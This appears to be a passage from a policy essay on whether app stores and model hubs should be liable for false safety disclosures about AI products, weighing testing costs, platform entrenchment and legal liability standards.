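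The usual objection to liability is that it leads marketplaces to remove too many products. Suppose a marketplace earns €2,000 a year from each of 1,000 AI products, and would owe €100,000 a year for each one with a false safety disclosure. If 3% of the disclosures are false, it would owe an average of €3,000 a year per product, more than it earns. It would therefore make sense to remove all 1,000, including the 970 whose disclosures are true.

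But suppose a €500 test reliably identified the false ones. The marketplace would then spend €500,000 on tests, remove 30 products and keep €1.94 million in income from the rest. Whether liability leads to testing or mass removal therefore depends on the cost of testing a claim. Lawmakers should limit liability to claims that a gatekeeper can test. For example, a store might be liable for failing to notice that an image app has no nudity filter, but not for accepting a false account of who red-teamed the model.

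It is harder to avoid entrenching the largest platforms. Apple can easily afford 50 more testers, but a hub with ten staff might have to close, leaving developers with fewer places to distribute their products. Large gatekeepers could also use safety checks as an excuse to delay a rival's product. The EU's lower limits on fines for small companies help a little, but a small hub would still have to pay for the checks. Applying the duties only above a certain number of downloads would help more, because it would also concentrate testing on the products that most people use.

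Gorwa and Veale compare three ways for a hub to judge a model with three legal standards. Judging it by its intended use resembles liability for intent, acting on known misuse resembles liability for knowledge, and judging it by everything it could do resembles strict liability, where good faith is no defence. Strict liability would be too harsh for a hub that hosts general-purpose models, since almost any of them could do some harm. A knowledge standard is fairer but gives gatekeepers a reason not to check. Lawmakers could fix that by requiring a few inexpensive tests and shielding gatekeepers that run them honestly from liability, even if a false claim gets through. Gatekeepers should lose this protection if they receive credible evidence that a disclosure is false and do nothing.
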